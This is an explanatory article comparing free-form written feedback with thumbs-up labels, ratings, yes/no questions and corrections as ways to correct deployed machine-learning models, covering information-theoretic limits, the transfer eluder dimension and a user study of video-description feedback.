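# Free-form language feedback compared with correctness labels, ratings and yes/no questions for correcting machine-learning models

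## The ways a user can correct a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training process adjusts to fit data. A deployed model is one that people outside the development team use. Often only the user can spot the model's mistakes, because only the user knows what the request meant. Users can report a mistake in their own words, which is called free-form feedback. Most products also offer constrained feedback, where users choose from options the designer has fixed in advance, such as a thumbs down, a score, or a yes or no. Choosing an option takes only a moment but conveys very little information. Users can explain almost anything in a written comment, but they have to write it and the model has to interpret it.

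*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) proposed a loop in which users train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), look at its output and correct it. With the paper's tool, Crayons, a user painted brushstrokes on an image to mark foreground and background, saw the new segmentation immediately, and painted again wherever it was wrong. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) defines interactive machine learning by its updates, which are rapid (the model changes as soon as the user gives input), focused (only one aspect changes) and incremental (no single update changes much). In the ordinary workflow, by contrast, specialists gather everyone's input and later return with a model that may behave quite differently.

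Brushstrokes are still labels, but people also want to give other kinds of feedback. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier, with explanations of its predictions, and invited them to fix its mistakes in any way they liked. The roughly 500 comments included suggestions for other features the classifier should use, changes to how much each feature should count, and changes to what it extracted from the text. This is evidence of what people can offer when a researcher asks, but not of what they would volunteer in everyday use. A 2008 experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal is stronger evidence because participants gave guidance without being asked. They taught a simulated cook to bake a cake by giving rewards and penalties, and were told that they could not tell it what to do next. They tried to anyway, by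 rewarding objects they wanted the cook to pick up, such as an empty bowl. When the researchers changed the system to treat those rewards as guidance, it learned significantly better.

Richer input was sometimes hard to give. In another of the case studies, people could inspect and adjust a text classifier's reasoning. Most of them made it more accurate, but all of them had trouble, partly because they had to choose among thousands of word features.

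### One mistake, five ways to correct it

Suppose a purchasing manager asks a company's assistant which suppliers made late deliveries in March. The assistant turns the question into a database query, but filters on the order date instead of the delivery date. The query leaves out a February order that arrived two weeks overdue on 20 March, and includes an order placed on 28 March that arrived overdue in April. The resulting list of suppliers looks correct unless the manager remembers one of those deliveries.

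The manager can press thumbs down. This is a correctness label, a one-bit judgement of whether an output is right or wrong, good or bad. It doesn't identify the error, since the manager would press the same button if the assistant had misspelt a supplier's name.

A user who gives the answer 2 out of 5 is rating it on a fixed scale. The rating adds information about how bad the answer is, but a 2 could equally come from someone who thinks the list is mostly right and never gives more than 3.

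The system might ask the manager a yes/no question: "Did you mean the delivery date?" A yes settles what the manager meant, but only because the system had already singled out the right fault. If it had asked about cancelled orders, the manager could have answered truthfully without correcting the error.

If the interface displays the query, the manager can replace the order-date column with the delivery-date column. This is a correction, in which the user supplies the right output or replaces the part that is wrong. A correction can be constrained (picking a column from a menu) or open (retyping the list), but either way the user has to know the right answer.

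Or the manager can write, "You went by when we placed the order. I meant when the goods arrived." This is free-form feedback. It is also a critique, which is a comment by a person or a model that states what is wrong with an output. Users often write such comments unprompted in their next message, and these are called naturally occurring feedback. In many experiments, a second model plays the user and writes the comment, which is called simulated feedback.

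*NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) describes a system very close to this example. It showed the user a plain-language explanation of a database query, took a written comment on it, and converted the comment into a set of edits to the query. The comments were often ambiguous on their own. "Find last name" could mean replacing the first name with the last name or adding the last name to it, and the system needed the original question, which asked for the full name, to tell which. After one comment, it got the query exactly right in 41 percent of test cases and left it further from correct than before in 17 percent. The system used a language model that is small by current standards, so these figures are out of date, but a better model would still have to resolve the ambiguity in the comments.

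### How the channels differ

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies human feedback along nine dimensions, with seven criteria for its quality. Several of these are directly relevant to choosing between free-form language and labels, ratings or yes/no questions, and the table applies them to the supplier example.

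| Channel | Who starts the exchange | Judges or instructs | Locates the fault | Demand on the user | Interpretation left to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness label | Usually the user | Judges | No | One press | Reading it is trivial; the cause is a guess |
| Rating | User or system | Judges | No | A press and some thought | As above, and people use scales differently |
| Yes/no question | The system | Confirms or rejects a guess | Only if the guess was right | Reading, then a press | Little |
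| Correction | Usually the user | Instructs | Yes | Knowing the right answer | Little for this answer; more for the next one |
| Free-form feedback | Usually the user | Either, or both | If the user chooses to | Typing, and putting the fault into words | The most |

Whether the system requests feedback or the user volunteers it affects what the feedback means. Developers know how the system picks the outputs it asks about, but users who volunteer feedback pick the outputs themselves. Metz and colleagues note that an optional thumbs up or down probably marks an unusually good or bad answer, so developers should not interpret it like a reply to a direct request. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the manager who presses nothing may be satisfied or may not have noticed the missing supplier.

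Their framework classifies feedback by intent as evaluating an answer ("bad answer"), instructing the model ("use the delivery date"), or describing features of the task in general. A manager who writes "for us, late always means later than the date in the contract" has described a rule that also applies to future questions, whereas a thumbs down applies to only one answer.

Locating the fault matters more as assistants take more steps. To answer the supplier question, a system might choose a table, write a filter, compare two dates and compose a summary. The manager's sentence identifies the faulty step, but a thumbs down at the end applies to all four, including the ones done correctly. Working out which steps were responsible for a result is called the credit assignment problem. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) explains that a person's feedback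 always arrives some time after the action that prompted it, and may refer to one moment or to a whole sequence.

Language is harder for the learner to use, however. In the formal part of their framework, Metz and colleagues describe a step that translates whatever the interface recorded into a target (the behaviour the feedback is about) and a value (how good that behaviour was). For a button, the translation is trivial because the press is already the value. For language, developers need another model to do it. The simplest one they mention is a sentiment classifier, which maps a comment to −1, 0 or +1. It would map the manager's comment to −1, the same value as a thumbs down. Free-form feedback therefore keeps its advantage only if the translation preserves the content of the comment.

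The same paper treats expressiveness and ease as separate qualities and does not assume that more expressive feedback is better. It suggests that simple explicit feedback can be the right choice for a closed task with a clearly defined outcome. The supplier question is fairly closed, and one well-aimed yes/no question is enough to correct the model. A request for a persuasive letter to the worst supplier would be more open, so a yes/no question might not be enough.

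### Where the feedback takes effect

A correction can change the present answer, later answers to the same user, or the model's weights for everyone.

In the current conversation, the assistant reads the manager's comment along with everything before it and runs the query again, without any change to its weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that this kind of adaptation stays within the dialogue and is lost once the feedback is no longer in the context. If the manager asks about April in a new conversation, the assistant may well use the order date again.

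Developers can carry a fix over to later conversations by storing it outside the model. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this early on with GPT-3, which tended to answer "What word is similar to good?" with a word that sounds similar. The system saved each misunderstood question with the user's clarification. When a new question resembled an old one, the system looked up the clarification and added it to the prompt. The model also output its interpretation of each question, so a user could object to it without knowing the right answer. That would suit the manager, who can immediately reject "suppliers with late orders placed in March" but has no list of the right suppliers. The *MemPrompt* tests used simulated users.

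OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can correct a remembered detail by saying it is wrong or by editing the memory summary. According to *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), production assistants overwhelmingly leave the weights frozen and rely on this kind of memory, even though stored notes take up space in the limited text a model can read at once and lose detail when summarised repeatedly.

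Changing the weights affects every user, and a developer can use feedback long after a user gives it. OpenAI puts training behind a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone". Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user presses thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's identity, and may train on it. The developer therefore receives the one-bit rating together with the text around it, quite possibly including a complaint in the next message. Some companies update their models much sooner after receiving feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into a training signal and ships new weights as often as every five hours.

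A fix that suits one manager may be wrong for everyone else, so someone has to decide how widely each piece of feedback should apply. Li and colleagues therefore split each message into parts, which would be impossible with a single rating. Suppose the manager writes, "I meant the delivery date, put the biggest suppliers first, and draft an email to the worst one." The delivery date is a requirement that any valid answer had to meet, so their method would train it into the model's default behaviour. The sorting order is a preference that suits some occasions, and a separate component learns when to apply it. The email is a new request and gives no information about the old answer.

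### How feedback becomes training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which adjusts its weights so that its outputs become more like those examples. A corrected query can be used directly as an example, whereas a thumbs down contains no right answer for the model to imitate.

For judgements, developers use reinforcement learning. Each output gets a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Nobody can score millions of outputs by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a limited set of human judgements and use it to predict how good any new output is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

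The arithmetic of the middle step is short. With ratings, training shrinks the squared gap between the reward model's prediction and the number the person gave. With comparisons, where a person picks the better of two outputs, the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the predicted reward. If the two rewards are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73 percent. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

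Developers can train a model on a comment in several ways, even though it is neither a finished output nor a number. They can convert it into a number, which loses information as described above. They can have a model rewrite the answer using the comment and then fine-tune on the rewrite. Or they can use self-distillation, which trains a model to produce unaided what it produces when given extra information, in this case the comment. Li and colleagues use self-distillation for requirements, partly because rewriting tends to change things the user never complained about.

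### What a fair comparison holds constant

To show that words beat buttons, or the reverse, an experiment has to keep three other things equal, and few manage it.

Users may report different errors through different types of feedback, which makes the types hard to compare. If users press thumbs down on trivial slips and write comments only about serious failures, a model trained on the comments learns from different errors as well as a different type of feedback. A cleaner design collects every type of feedback on the same faulty outputs.

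A fair comparison also has to account for users' time. If writing a comment takes as long as pressing a button ten times, one comment should be compared with ten labels on ten different answers. Comparing it with a single label would overstate the benefit of comments.

The learning algorithm is the hardest factor to keep the same across feedback types because comments, unlike labels, need interpreting. If a strong outside model interprets them, some of the improvement may come from that model's own knowledge and would have appeared without the user's feedback.

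*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, on ten tasks such as simulated walking and driving. It kept the learning conditions largely equal by using the same dataset size, reward model design and scheme for adding errors for each type. Descriptive feedback generally did best, but a "description" here was a score attached to a cluster of similar situations and contained no language. The comparison also ignored the time a person would need to give each type of feedback, counting an improved stretch of behaviour and a score from 1 to 10 as one item each.

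*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) comes closer to the deployed case. Its authors work for a company that makes memory systems for AI agents, and they tested the company's system on 97 simulated bank-service tasks with the model's weights frozen. After each attempt, the agent wrote a lesson into its memory. In one condition it was told only whether it had succeeded; in the other it also received the verified sequence of actions after a failure. Success rose to 1.6 times the no-memory baseline with the one-bit verdict and to 2.6 times with corrections. Because the tasks, model and memory system were the same in both conditions, the comparison isolates the effect of the type of feedback unusually well. But the test favours corrections, because the benchmark supplied them without error or human effort, and because the agent faced each task four times, so a correction could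 give it the answer to a task it was about to repeat.

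## How much each kind of feedback can tell a model, in theory

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question whose two answers were equally likely. If a model is right with probability p, a correctness label on one of its outputs carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. H is the entropy of the label. It is 1 bit for a model that is right half the time, about 0.29 bits for one that is right 95 percent of the time, and 0.08 bits at 99 percent, because a label that anyone could have predicted adds very little. Labels therefore become less informative as the model improves. At 95 percent accuracy it takes three or four of them to convey one bit, and at 99 percent about twelve. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from an AI governance group at the University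 of Oxford, applies the same ceiling to reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, where each attempt is most informative if the model succeeds half the time.

A 5-point rating carries at most log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, and reaches that maximum only if users give all five scores equally often. If 50 percent of ratings are 5s, 30 percent are 4s, 10 percent are 3s, and 2s and 1s make up 5 percent each, a rating carries 1.8 bits on average. Choosing the better of two outputs conveys at most one bit, as *Feedback Descent* (2025) points out.

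These bits mostly show whether something is wrong and reveal very little about what it is. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes step-by-step written feedback for reasoning models, notes that solutions with quite different errors can receive the same score. Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant could have made any of eight equally likely mistakes, such as using the wrong date column or the wrong month. Identifying which one it made takes log₂(8) = 3 bits, and a thumbs down provides none of them.

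A yes/no question also has a ceiling of one bit, but the system can choose a question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly. Three such questions are enough for the eight mistakes, ten can separate 1,024 possibilities, and twenty about a million. Fewer will do if the system already has a good guess. If one of 1,000 candidates has a 90 percent chance of being right, the system can ask about that one first and only start halving the others if the answer is no, which takes about two questions on average. The catch is that the right candidate has to be on the list. (A later section covers systems that pick their questions this way.)

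### What wrong answers cost

People sometimes press the wrong button. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten answers are correct is only 35 percent. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to only about 75 percent, and it takes 30 questions instead of ten.

*Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) analyses a better method, which never discards a candidate. It gives every candidate a weight, lowers the weights of those that conflict with each new answer, and uses the weights to pick the next question. With error rate p, each answer gives 1 − H(p) bits, which is also the capacity of a communication channel that flips each bit with probability p. At 10 percent error, that is about 0.53 bits, so separating 1,000 candidates takes about 19 questions instead of the 10 needed with error-free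 answers, plus some extra that depends on how certain the system needs to be. At 20 percent error it takes about 36, and if users answer at random, no number of questions is enough. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), roughly log₂(n) / (1 − H(p)) questions are necessary as well as sufficient when the number of candidates, n, is large, so no strategy can do much better.

Labeling errors do more damage when the model is more accurate. If a model is right 95 percent of the time and users mislabel 10 percent of both its correct and its incorrect outputs, they will mark 14 percent of all outputs as wrong, and about two thirds of those will be correct. These errors reduce the information in each label from 0.29 bits to about 0.12.

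All of these figures hold only if errors are independent. A manager who misunderstands "delivery date" will probably give the same wrong answer when asked again, so repeating the question won't correct the error. The next section covers how often real people make mistakes and how much worse they get when tired.

### Why the ceiling for text is misleading

Written feedback can, in theory, carry far more information than a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), which compares the two as training signals, calculates a maximum of about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), against 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10. The calculation assumes a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so each token could carry up to 17.2 bits.

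On the same assumption, the manager's comment, "You went by when we placed the order. I meant when the goods arrived," is about 16 tokens long and could carry 275 bits. But that counts every possible string of 16 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Oxford AIGI estimates that a well-trained language model gains only about 3 bits from each new token of text, so the comment would carry roughly 50 bits. Most of those are about phrasing, such as whether the manager writes "when the goods arrived" or "the delivery date". If there were eight possible mistakes, the part that identifies the right one would still carry 3 bits. However, the comment supplies all three at once, and the manager could also have described a ninth mistake that nobody had thought of.

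How much a reader can learn from a message also depends on the reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. In the standard theory, they contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. The paper therefore defines information by what a given class of predictors can do with a message. The sentiment classifier from the previous section turns each comment into −1, 0 or +1, so it can pass on at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, per comment, however detailed the comment is.

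Some bits are also more relevant than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works better than training a model to imitate its own successful answers. Imitation gives the model something to learn from in every token, while reinforcement learning often gives it only one bit for a whole attempt. The post argues that this bit is entirely about success at the task, whereas most of the information in the tokens is about incidental wording. This is a good reason not to rank types of feedback by the most information they can carry. The same applies to users' comments, which may include greetings, background and complaints about something else.

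### Learning from comments when the score is hidden

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better measure, which counts only the information that helps the learner act well. In the paper's setup, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. In the supplier example, the action is a database query, the feedback is the manager's comment, and the hidden reward is how well the resulting list meets the manager's needs.

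Each hypothesis the learner considers is a text describing what might be going on, such as "the manager wants suppliers whose goods arrived late in March". A hypothesis verifier outputs 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback on an action, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. Xu and colleagues compare this to a unit test in programming, because passing only means that nothing has contradicted the hypothesis so far. After the manager's comment, the verifier would penalise every hypothesis that uses the order date, but it couldn't distinguish one that includes cancelled orders from one that leaves them out.

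The theory rests on three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is in the set, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis how good each action would be if it were true.
- The learner has a verifier, which means that it can interpret the feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased. Individual comments may mislead, but on average the true hypothesis gets the lowest penalty.

The measure itself is the *transfer eluder dimension*. It adapts the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learners that do see the reward. Roughly, it is the largest number of actions a learner could try in a row with each one still able to come as a surprise. More exactly, an action a is still open after the actions a₁ to aₙ if there are two hypotheses η and η′ for which

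Σ (average penalty of η on aᵢ − lowest possible average penalty on aᵢ) ≤ ε², but |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε.

The averages are over the feedback that would arrive if η′ were true, r is the reward each hypothesis predicts, and ε is a small tolerance. The first condition means that the earlier feedback can't separate the two hypotheses, and the second that they still predict different rewards for a. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is open given the actions before it. It is small if a single comment rules out most of the hypotheses that predict different rewards, and infinite if the feedback is random text.

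### Five steps with ten options each

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a reasoning problem in which a solution has L steps, each step has S options, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. A combination lock with five dials and ten digits per dial is the same problem with S = 10 and L = 5. The table's middle columns give the order of the dimension, ignoring constant factors. The last column gives the most attempts a systematic learner could need, found by direct counting.

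| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | For S = 10, L = 5 | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 | 46 |
| Position of the first wrong step, and the right step | L | 5 | 6 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | 2 |

A learner told only whether each attempt is right or wrong has to try combinations one by one. If it is also told where the first error is, it can solve one dial at a time. Each dial takes at most nine failures, because after nine wrong digits only one remains, so a five-dial lock opens by the 46th attempt. If the feedback also includes the correct digit, each failure solves at least one dial.

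*Feedback Descent* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It proves that, under assumptions about the quality of the feedback, learning from scores alone can become exponentially slower as the number of things the learner could change grows, while learning from comments that point in the right direction avoids this slowdown.

The gap is so large because these kinds of feedback carry very different amounts of information. A correctness label answers one yes/no question, whether the guess is exactly the right combination. A random guess is right once in 100,000 tries, so the answer is almost always no, and the label carries only about 0.0002 bits. The position of the first error carries about 0.5 bits on average, which is nearly 3,000 times as much but still less than one well-chosen yes/no question. Seventeen questions such as "Is the first digit below five?" would be enough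 to find the combination, since log₂(100,000) is about 16.6.

### The gain comes from content

The position of the first error has only five possible values, so an interface could collect it with one button per step, and the learner would gain exactly as much as from a sentence. The table therefore does not prove that free-form language is more informative than buttons.

Other constrained messages also work. If the user rates each attempt from 0 to 5 by counting the correct digits, the learner can change one dial at a time, see whether the rating rises or falls, and again need at most 46 attempts. If the user marks every digit right or wrong, ten attempts are enough. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues analyse this last type of feedback for strings of 0s and 1s. The dimension drops to 1, while the number of attempts needed by a learner that sees only the reward doubles with each extra digit.

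Step labels have also worked in practice. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early experiment with mathematical problems, a large reward model replaced human labellers and judged either each step of a solution or only the outcome. Smaller reward models trained on the step judgements were significantly better at picking a correct solution out of 500 than those trained on the outcome judgements, regardless of the amount of training data.

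Conversely, a sentence can be as uninformative as a thumbs down. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the same theory to critiques and find that the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect" leaves the worst case at S^L. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics still failed 29 percent of its training problems on all four attempts. When it retried those problems after being given that sentence, it solved 7 percent of them. After a step-by-step critique written by a model, it solved 55 percent, even though only 60 percent of the critiques were valid. Some of that gain may come from the critic's knowledge of mathematics. Adding the correct final answer to the sentence made no difference, although the answer contains many more bits, presumably because the model couldn't work backwards from it to the reasoning.

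### A guarantee, and an algorithm that uses it

Xu and colleagues chose the reasoning problem to make a point, so they also prove a general result. They call feedback *discriminative* if, whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the verifier can distinguish them using the feedback on that action. For such feedback, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from reward, after rescaling the penalties by a constant (Proposition 1). If the user's words contain at least as much information about the reward as a score would, then by this measure learning from the words is no harder than learning from the score.

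Many real comments don't meet the condition. A manager who writes only "put the biggest suppliers first" hasn't indicated whether the list was right, as a thumbs up or down would have done. The proposition gives no guarantee for such a comment. It might still be more useful than the label, but showing that would need a separate argument.

Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If some action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and acts on it, so that it either earns the reward or learns that the hypothesis was wrong. Its regret, meaning the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always taking the best action, grows no faster than

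T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √(transfer eluder dimension),

up to logarithmic factors. N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly: the guarantee needs 16 times as many rounds to halve it. For some verifiers with more structure, Xu and colleagues improve T^(3/4) to √T, which needs only four times as many. The dimension appears under a square root, so reducing it from 100,000 to 50 tightens the bound by a factor of about 45, other things being equal.

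The tested version of HELiX had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, propose three hypotheses with an action for each, then score every action under every hypothesis. It played Battleship, where the player hunts for three hidden ships, and Minesweeper, with 20 turns in each game. HELiX earned more reward than the same model proposing a single hypothesis and action per turn, but used about four times as many tokens. This is decent evidence for the algorithm, but not for language feedback over reward, because both versions received the same feedback. Most of that feedback was also constrained to hits, misses, numbers and a map of the board.

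### What happens if the learner misreads the user

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that feedback is unbiased. Random slips by the user or the verifier average out over many rounds, but systematic ones don't. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the verifier's average error is at most Δ, the bound grows by a term of order √Δ in every round. An error of 0.01 could lower the reward by about 0.1 of the maximum per round, up to a constant factor, and more feedback wouldn't reduce this loss. A manager who always blames the date filter when the fault is in the supplier table would cause systematic error. So would a model that reads every polite comment as approval.

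Xu and colleagues checked by hand how well a language model kept track of the possibilities in ten Battleship games. The true hypothesis was among the model's candidates at 96 percent of steps. But the feedback in Battleship is always true and hard to misread, so this doesn't show how well the model would handle an ambiguous comment from a user.

### Large dimensions don't prove that learning is hard

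A problem with a small transfer eluder dimension is easy to learn, but one with a large dimension isn't necessarily hard, because the dimension gives only an upper bound on difficulty. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the feedback always names the best action but contains no information about how good the others are. The dimension can then be infinite, yet HELiX solves the problem in one step.

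The ordinary eluder dimension can also be too pessimistic. Bakhtiari (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, shows that it ignores the local structure of a problem, and that analysing only the neighbourhood of the best model gives better guarantees in some settings. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses a related idea to prove that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards, apart from an extra term in the bound. So feedback that carries at most one bit isn't necessarily worse than exact scores.

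That doubt does not apply to the lock, where a learner who hears only "wrong" must try half the combinations on average. But a deployed model rarely starts with no knowledge of the task. If it gets each of the five steps right 80 percent of the time, independently, then 33 percent of its solutions are fully correct, and it needs about three attempts to produce one without any help in locating errors. The benefit of locating errors grows exponentially with the length of the task. At 50 steps with the same accuracy per step, the model would need about 70,000 attempts to produce one correct solution, compared with about 14 if it learned the position of the first error each time. Detailed feedback should therefore matter most for long tasks, and much less for short ones that the model can nearly do already.

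*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from a single total score at the end of a task is statistically no harder than learning from a score for every step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This seems to contradict the table. The method fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals. The proof assumes good coverage, meaning that the existing data includes, reasonably often, every combination of situation and step that a good solution would pass through.

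The lock fails that condition when the only reward is for opening it. A correct last digit earns a reward only if all the others are correct, so good coverage would require data that already includes the full combination, which random guesses find about once in 100,000 tries. If the score were the number of correct digits, each position could be judged separately, and random guesses would try each digit in each position a tenth of the time. The two results are compatible. If developers already have logs full of good and bad attempts, end-of-task scores may be nearly as useful as step-by-step feedback, but if the logs contain no successes, developers need feedback that narrows the search.

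### From one problem to the next

The numbers in the table all concern a single problem with a fixed answer, but developers also want a correction to improve the answers to later questions. *Learning from partial correction* (2017) studied a version of this problem before language models could follow comments. In its setup, an expert looks at a learner's prediction, accepts it if it is right, and otherwise fixes some part of it. If the prediction is a family tree of animals, the expert might specify that dolphin and whale belong in a group without zebra, and leave the rest of the tree alone.

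Because the expert decides which part to fix, the corrections aren't a random sample of the learner's errors. The usual guarantees about performance on new cases therefore don't apply directly, but the paper proves that similar guarantees hold. This partly answers the previous section's concern that users who volunteer feedback choose what to comment on. But the proof assumes that the expert checks every prediction the learner presents and changes something in each wrong one. A manager who didn't notice the missing supplier would violate that assumption.

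### The user's time is missing from the theory

The transfer eluder dimension measures difficulty in rounds of feedback, without accounting for how much work each round takes the user. The feedback in the table demands more of the user from top to bottom. A user may be able to judge the whole solution just by trying it and seeing that it fails. Finding the first error requires reading the steps in order, and correcting it requires knowing the right step. A user who can write out the full solution has little need for the model.

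Multiplying the number of rounds by the time each takes gives a simple estimate of the user's total time. Going by the orders in the table, with ten options per step, a correction takes a tenth as many rounds as pointing to the error, so it saves the user time only if it takes less than ten times as long to give. With two options per step, it would have to take less than twice as long.

The same calculation works for comments and labels. Suppose the manager needs 2 seconds to label an answer by pressing a button and 20 seconds to write a comment, so ten labels take as long as one comment. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the ten labels carry at most 2.9 bits in total. A comment that identifies which of eight possible mistakes the model made carries 3 bits, so the two are almost equal in bits per second. However, the labels show which of the ten answers were wrong, while the comment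 shows what was wrong with one of them.

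## Studies of people giving feedback: effort, quality and consistency

Experiments on people can show how long feedback takes and how good it is, which the theory leaves out. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) had people review the same outputs with four kinds of feedback, then trained models on each group's feedback.

### Four ways to review a video description

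The participants, who had a median age of 20 and took part for extra credit, watched short clips. Each clip came with a one-sentence description, such as "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor". Half of the descriptions were accurate, 25 percent had one error, 15 percent had two, and 10 percent were completely wrong. Each participant used one method throughout:

- **Yes/no:** say whether the description is accurate. This is a correctness label, since it judges a finished output.
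- **Error selection:** click on the wrong words.
- **Error correction:** select the wrong words and type replacements.
- **Free text:** type anything, including a new description.

Participants had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips, an average of 18 seconds per clip if they reviewed them all. The researchers dropped 13 of the 149 participants, whose average quality scores were below 60 percent, which left 31 to 35 people per method.

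Yes/no was the fastest method, followed by error selection. The two typing methods, free text and error correction, were far slower. Average times for free text and yes/no differed by 4.79 standard deviations (Cohen's d), although every response time included watching the clip. Overall, free text took no longer than error correction, within the precision of the study. All groups sped up, mostly between the first 25 clips and the next 25. By the last quarter, free text was significantly faster than error correction, which requires finding and editing each wrong word. If users have to type anyway, letting them write freely may take no extra time.

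Free text also got the highest quality scores overall (d = 0.83 over yes/no, 0.79 over error selection and 0.59 over error correction). The other three methods did not differ significantly from one another. But in the last quarter, free text scored below error selection and error correction. Its drop from the first quarter to the last was very large (d = 2.03). Participants were also typing faster by then, so they were probably writing less or taking less care.

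Shahriari and colleagues attribute the drop to fatigue or boredom. The time limit may also have contributed, because slow typists had to hurry to reach the last clip. Reviewing continuously for 30 minutes is closer to paid annotation than to ordinary use, and a purchasing manager who writes one comment a day is unlikely to tire in the same way.

### What the quality score rewards

To score a response, the researchers split each description into components, such as subject, action, object and place. Participants earned a point for each component they handled correctly, whether by leaving it alone or by fixing it, and the score was the number of points divided by the number of components. A yes/no answer scored 1 or 0. Free text and error correction could earn more than 1 if the participant added accurate details. For a description with four components and one error, the rules work out as follows:

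| What the participant does | Yes/no | Error selection | Error correction | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the error | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Catches the error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Catches it and adds one accurate detail | Not possible | Not possible | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Free-text users could therefore outscore yes/no users even if both groups spotted the same errors. Missing an error also lowered a yes/no user's score four times as much as anyone else's, so the 60 percent cut-off was stricter for yes/no users. If every description had four components, someone who approved all 100 without watching any clips would average 0.50 with yes/no and be excluded, but would average 0.76 with error selection and stay in the study.

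Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge that the scales differ and advise readers to look at changes over time instead of absolute scores. The fall in free-text scores is more trustworthy than their lead over the other formats because it compares free text with itself. Even so, some of the fall could come from participants who still caught the errors but stopped adding details.

The main analysis also excludes the half of the descriptions that had no errors. "No" is the right answer for all the rest, so a yes/no user who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The analysis therefore doesn't measure false alarms, which matter most when a model is usually right. The researchers repeated the analysis with the accurate descriptions included and report the same overall pattern.

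### Models trained on the four kinds of feedback

In the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned two models that take video and text as input, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA, to decide whether a description fitted a clip. They used 80 of the clips for training, ten for validation (checking progress during development) and ten for the final test. They trained a separate version of each model on each kind of feedback, and one version on the uncorrected descriptions without feedback.

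They also tried to get the benefits of free text without asking users to write it, by having the language model Llama 3 rewrite each description using the constrained feedback. The model only had to insert replacement words if the user had supplied them, but it had to predict what the description should have been if the user had just marked some words or answered "no". The table gives the accuracy of each version on the test clips.

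| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, as given | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten | Video-LLaVA, as given | Video-LLaVA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Error selection | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Error correction | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Among the kinds of feedback used as given, free text improved the models most. But yes/no answers, which take the least effort to give, still improved LLaVA-NeXT-Video by 40 points, compared with 50 for free text, and Video-LLaVA by 25 points, compared with 35.

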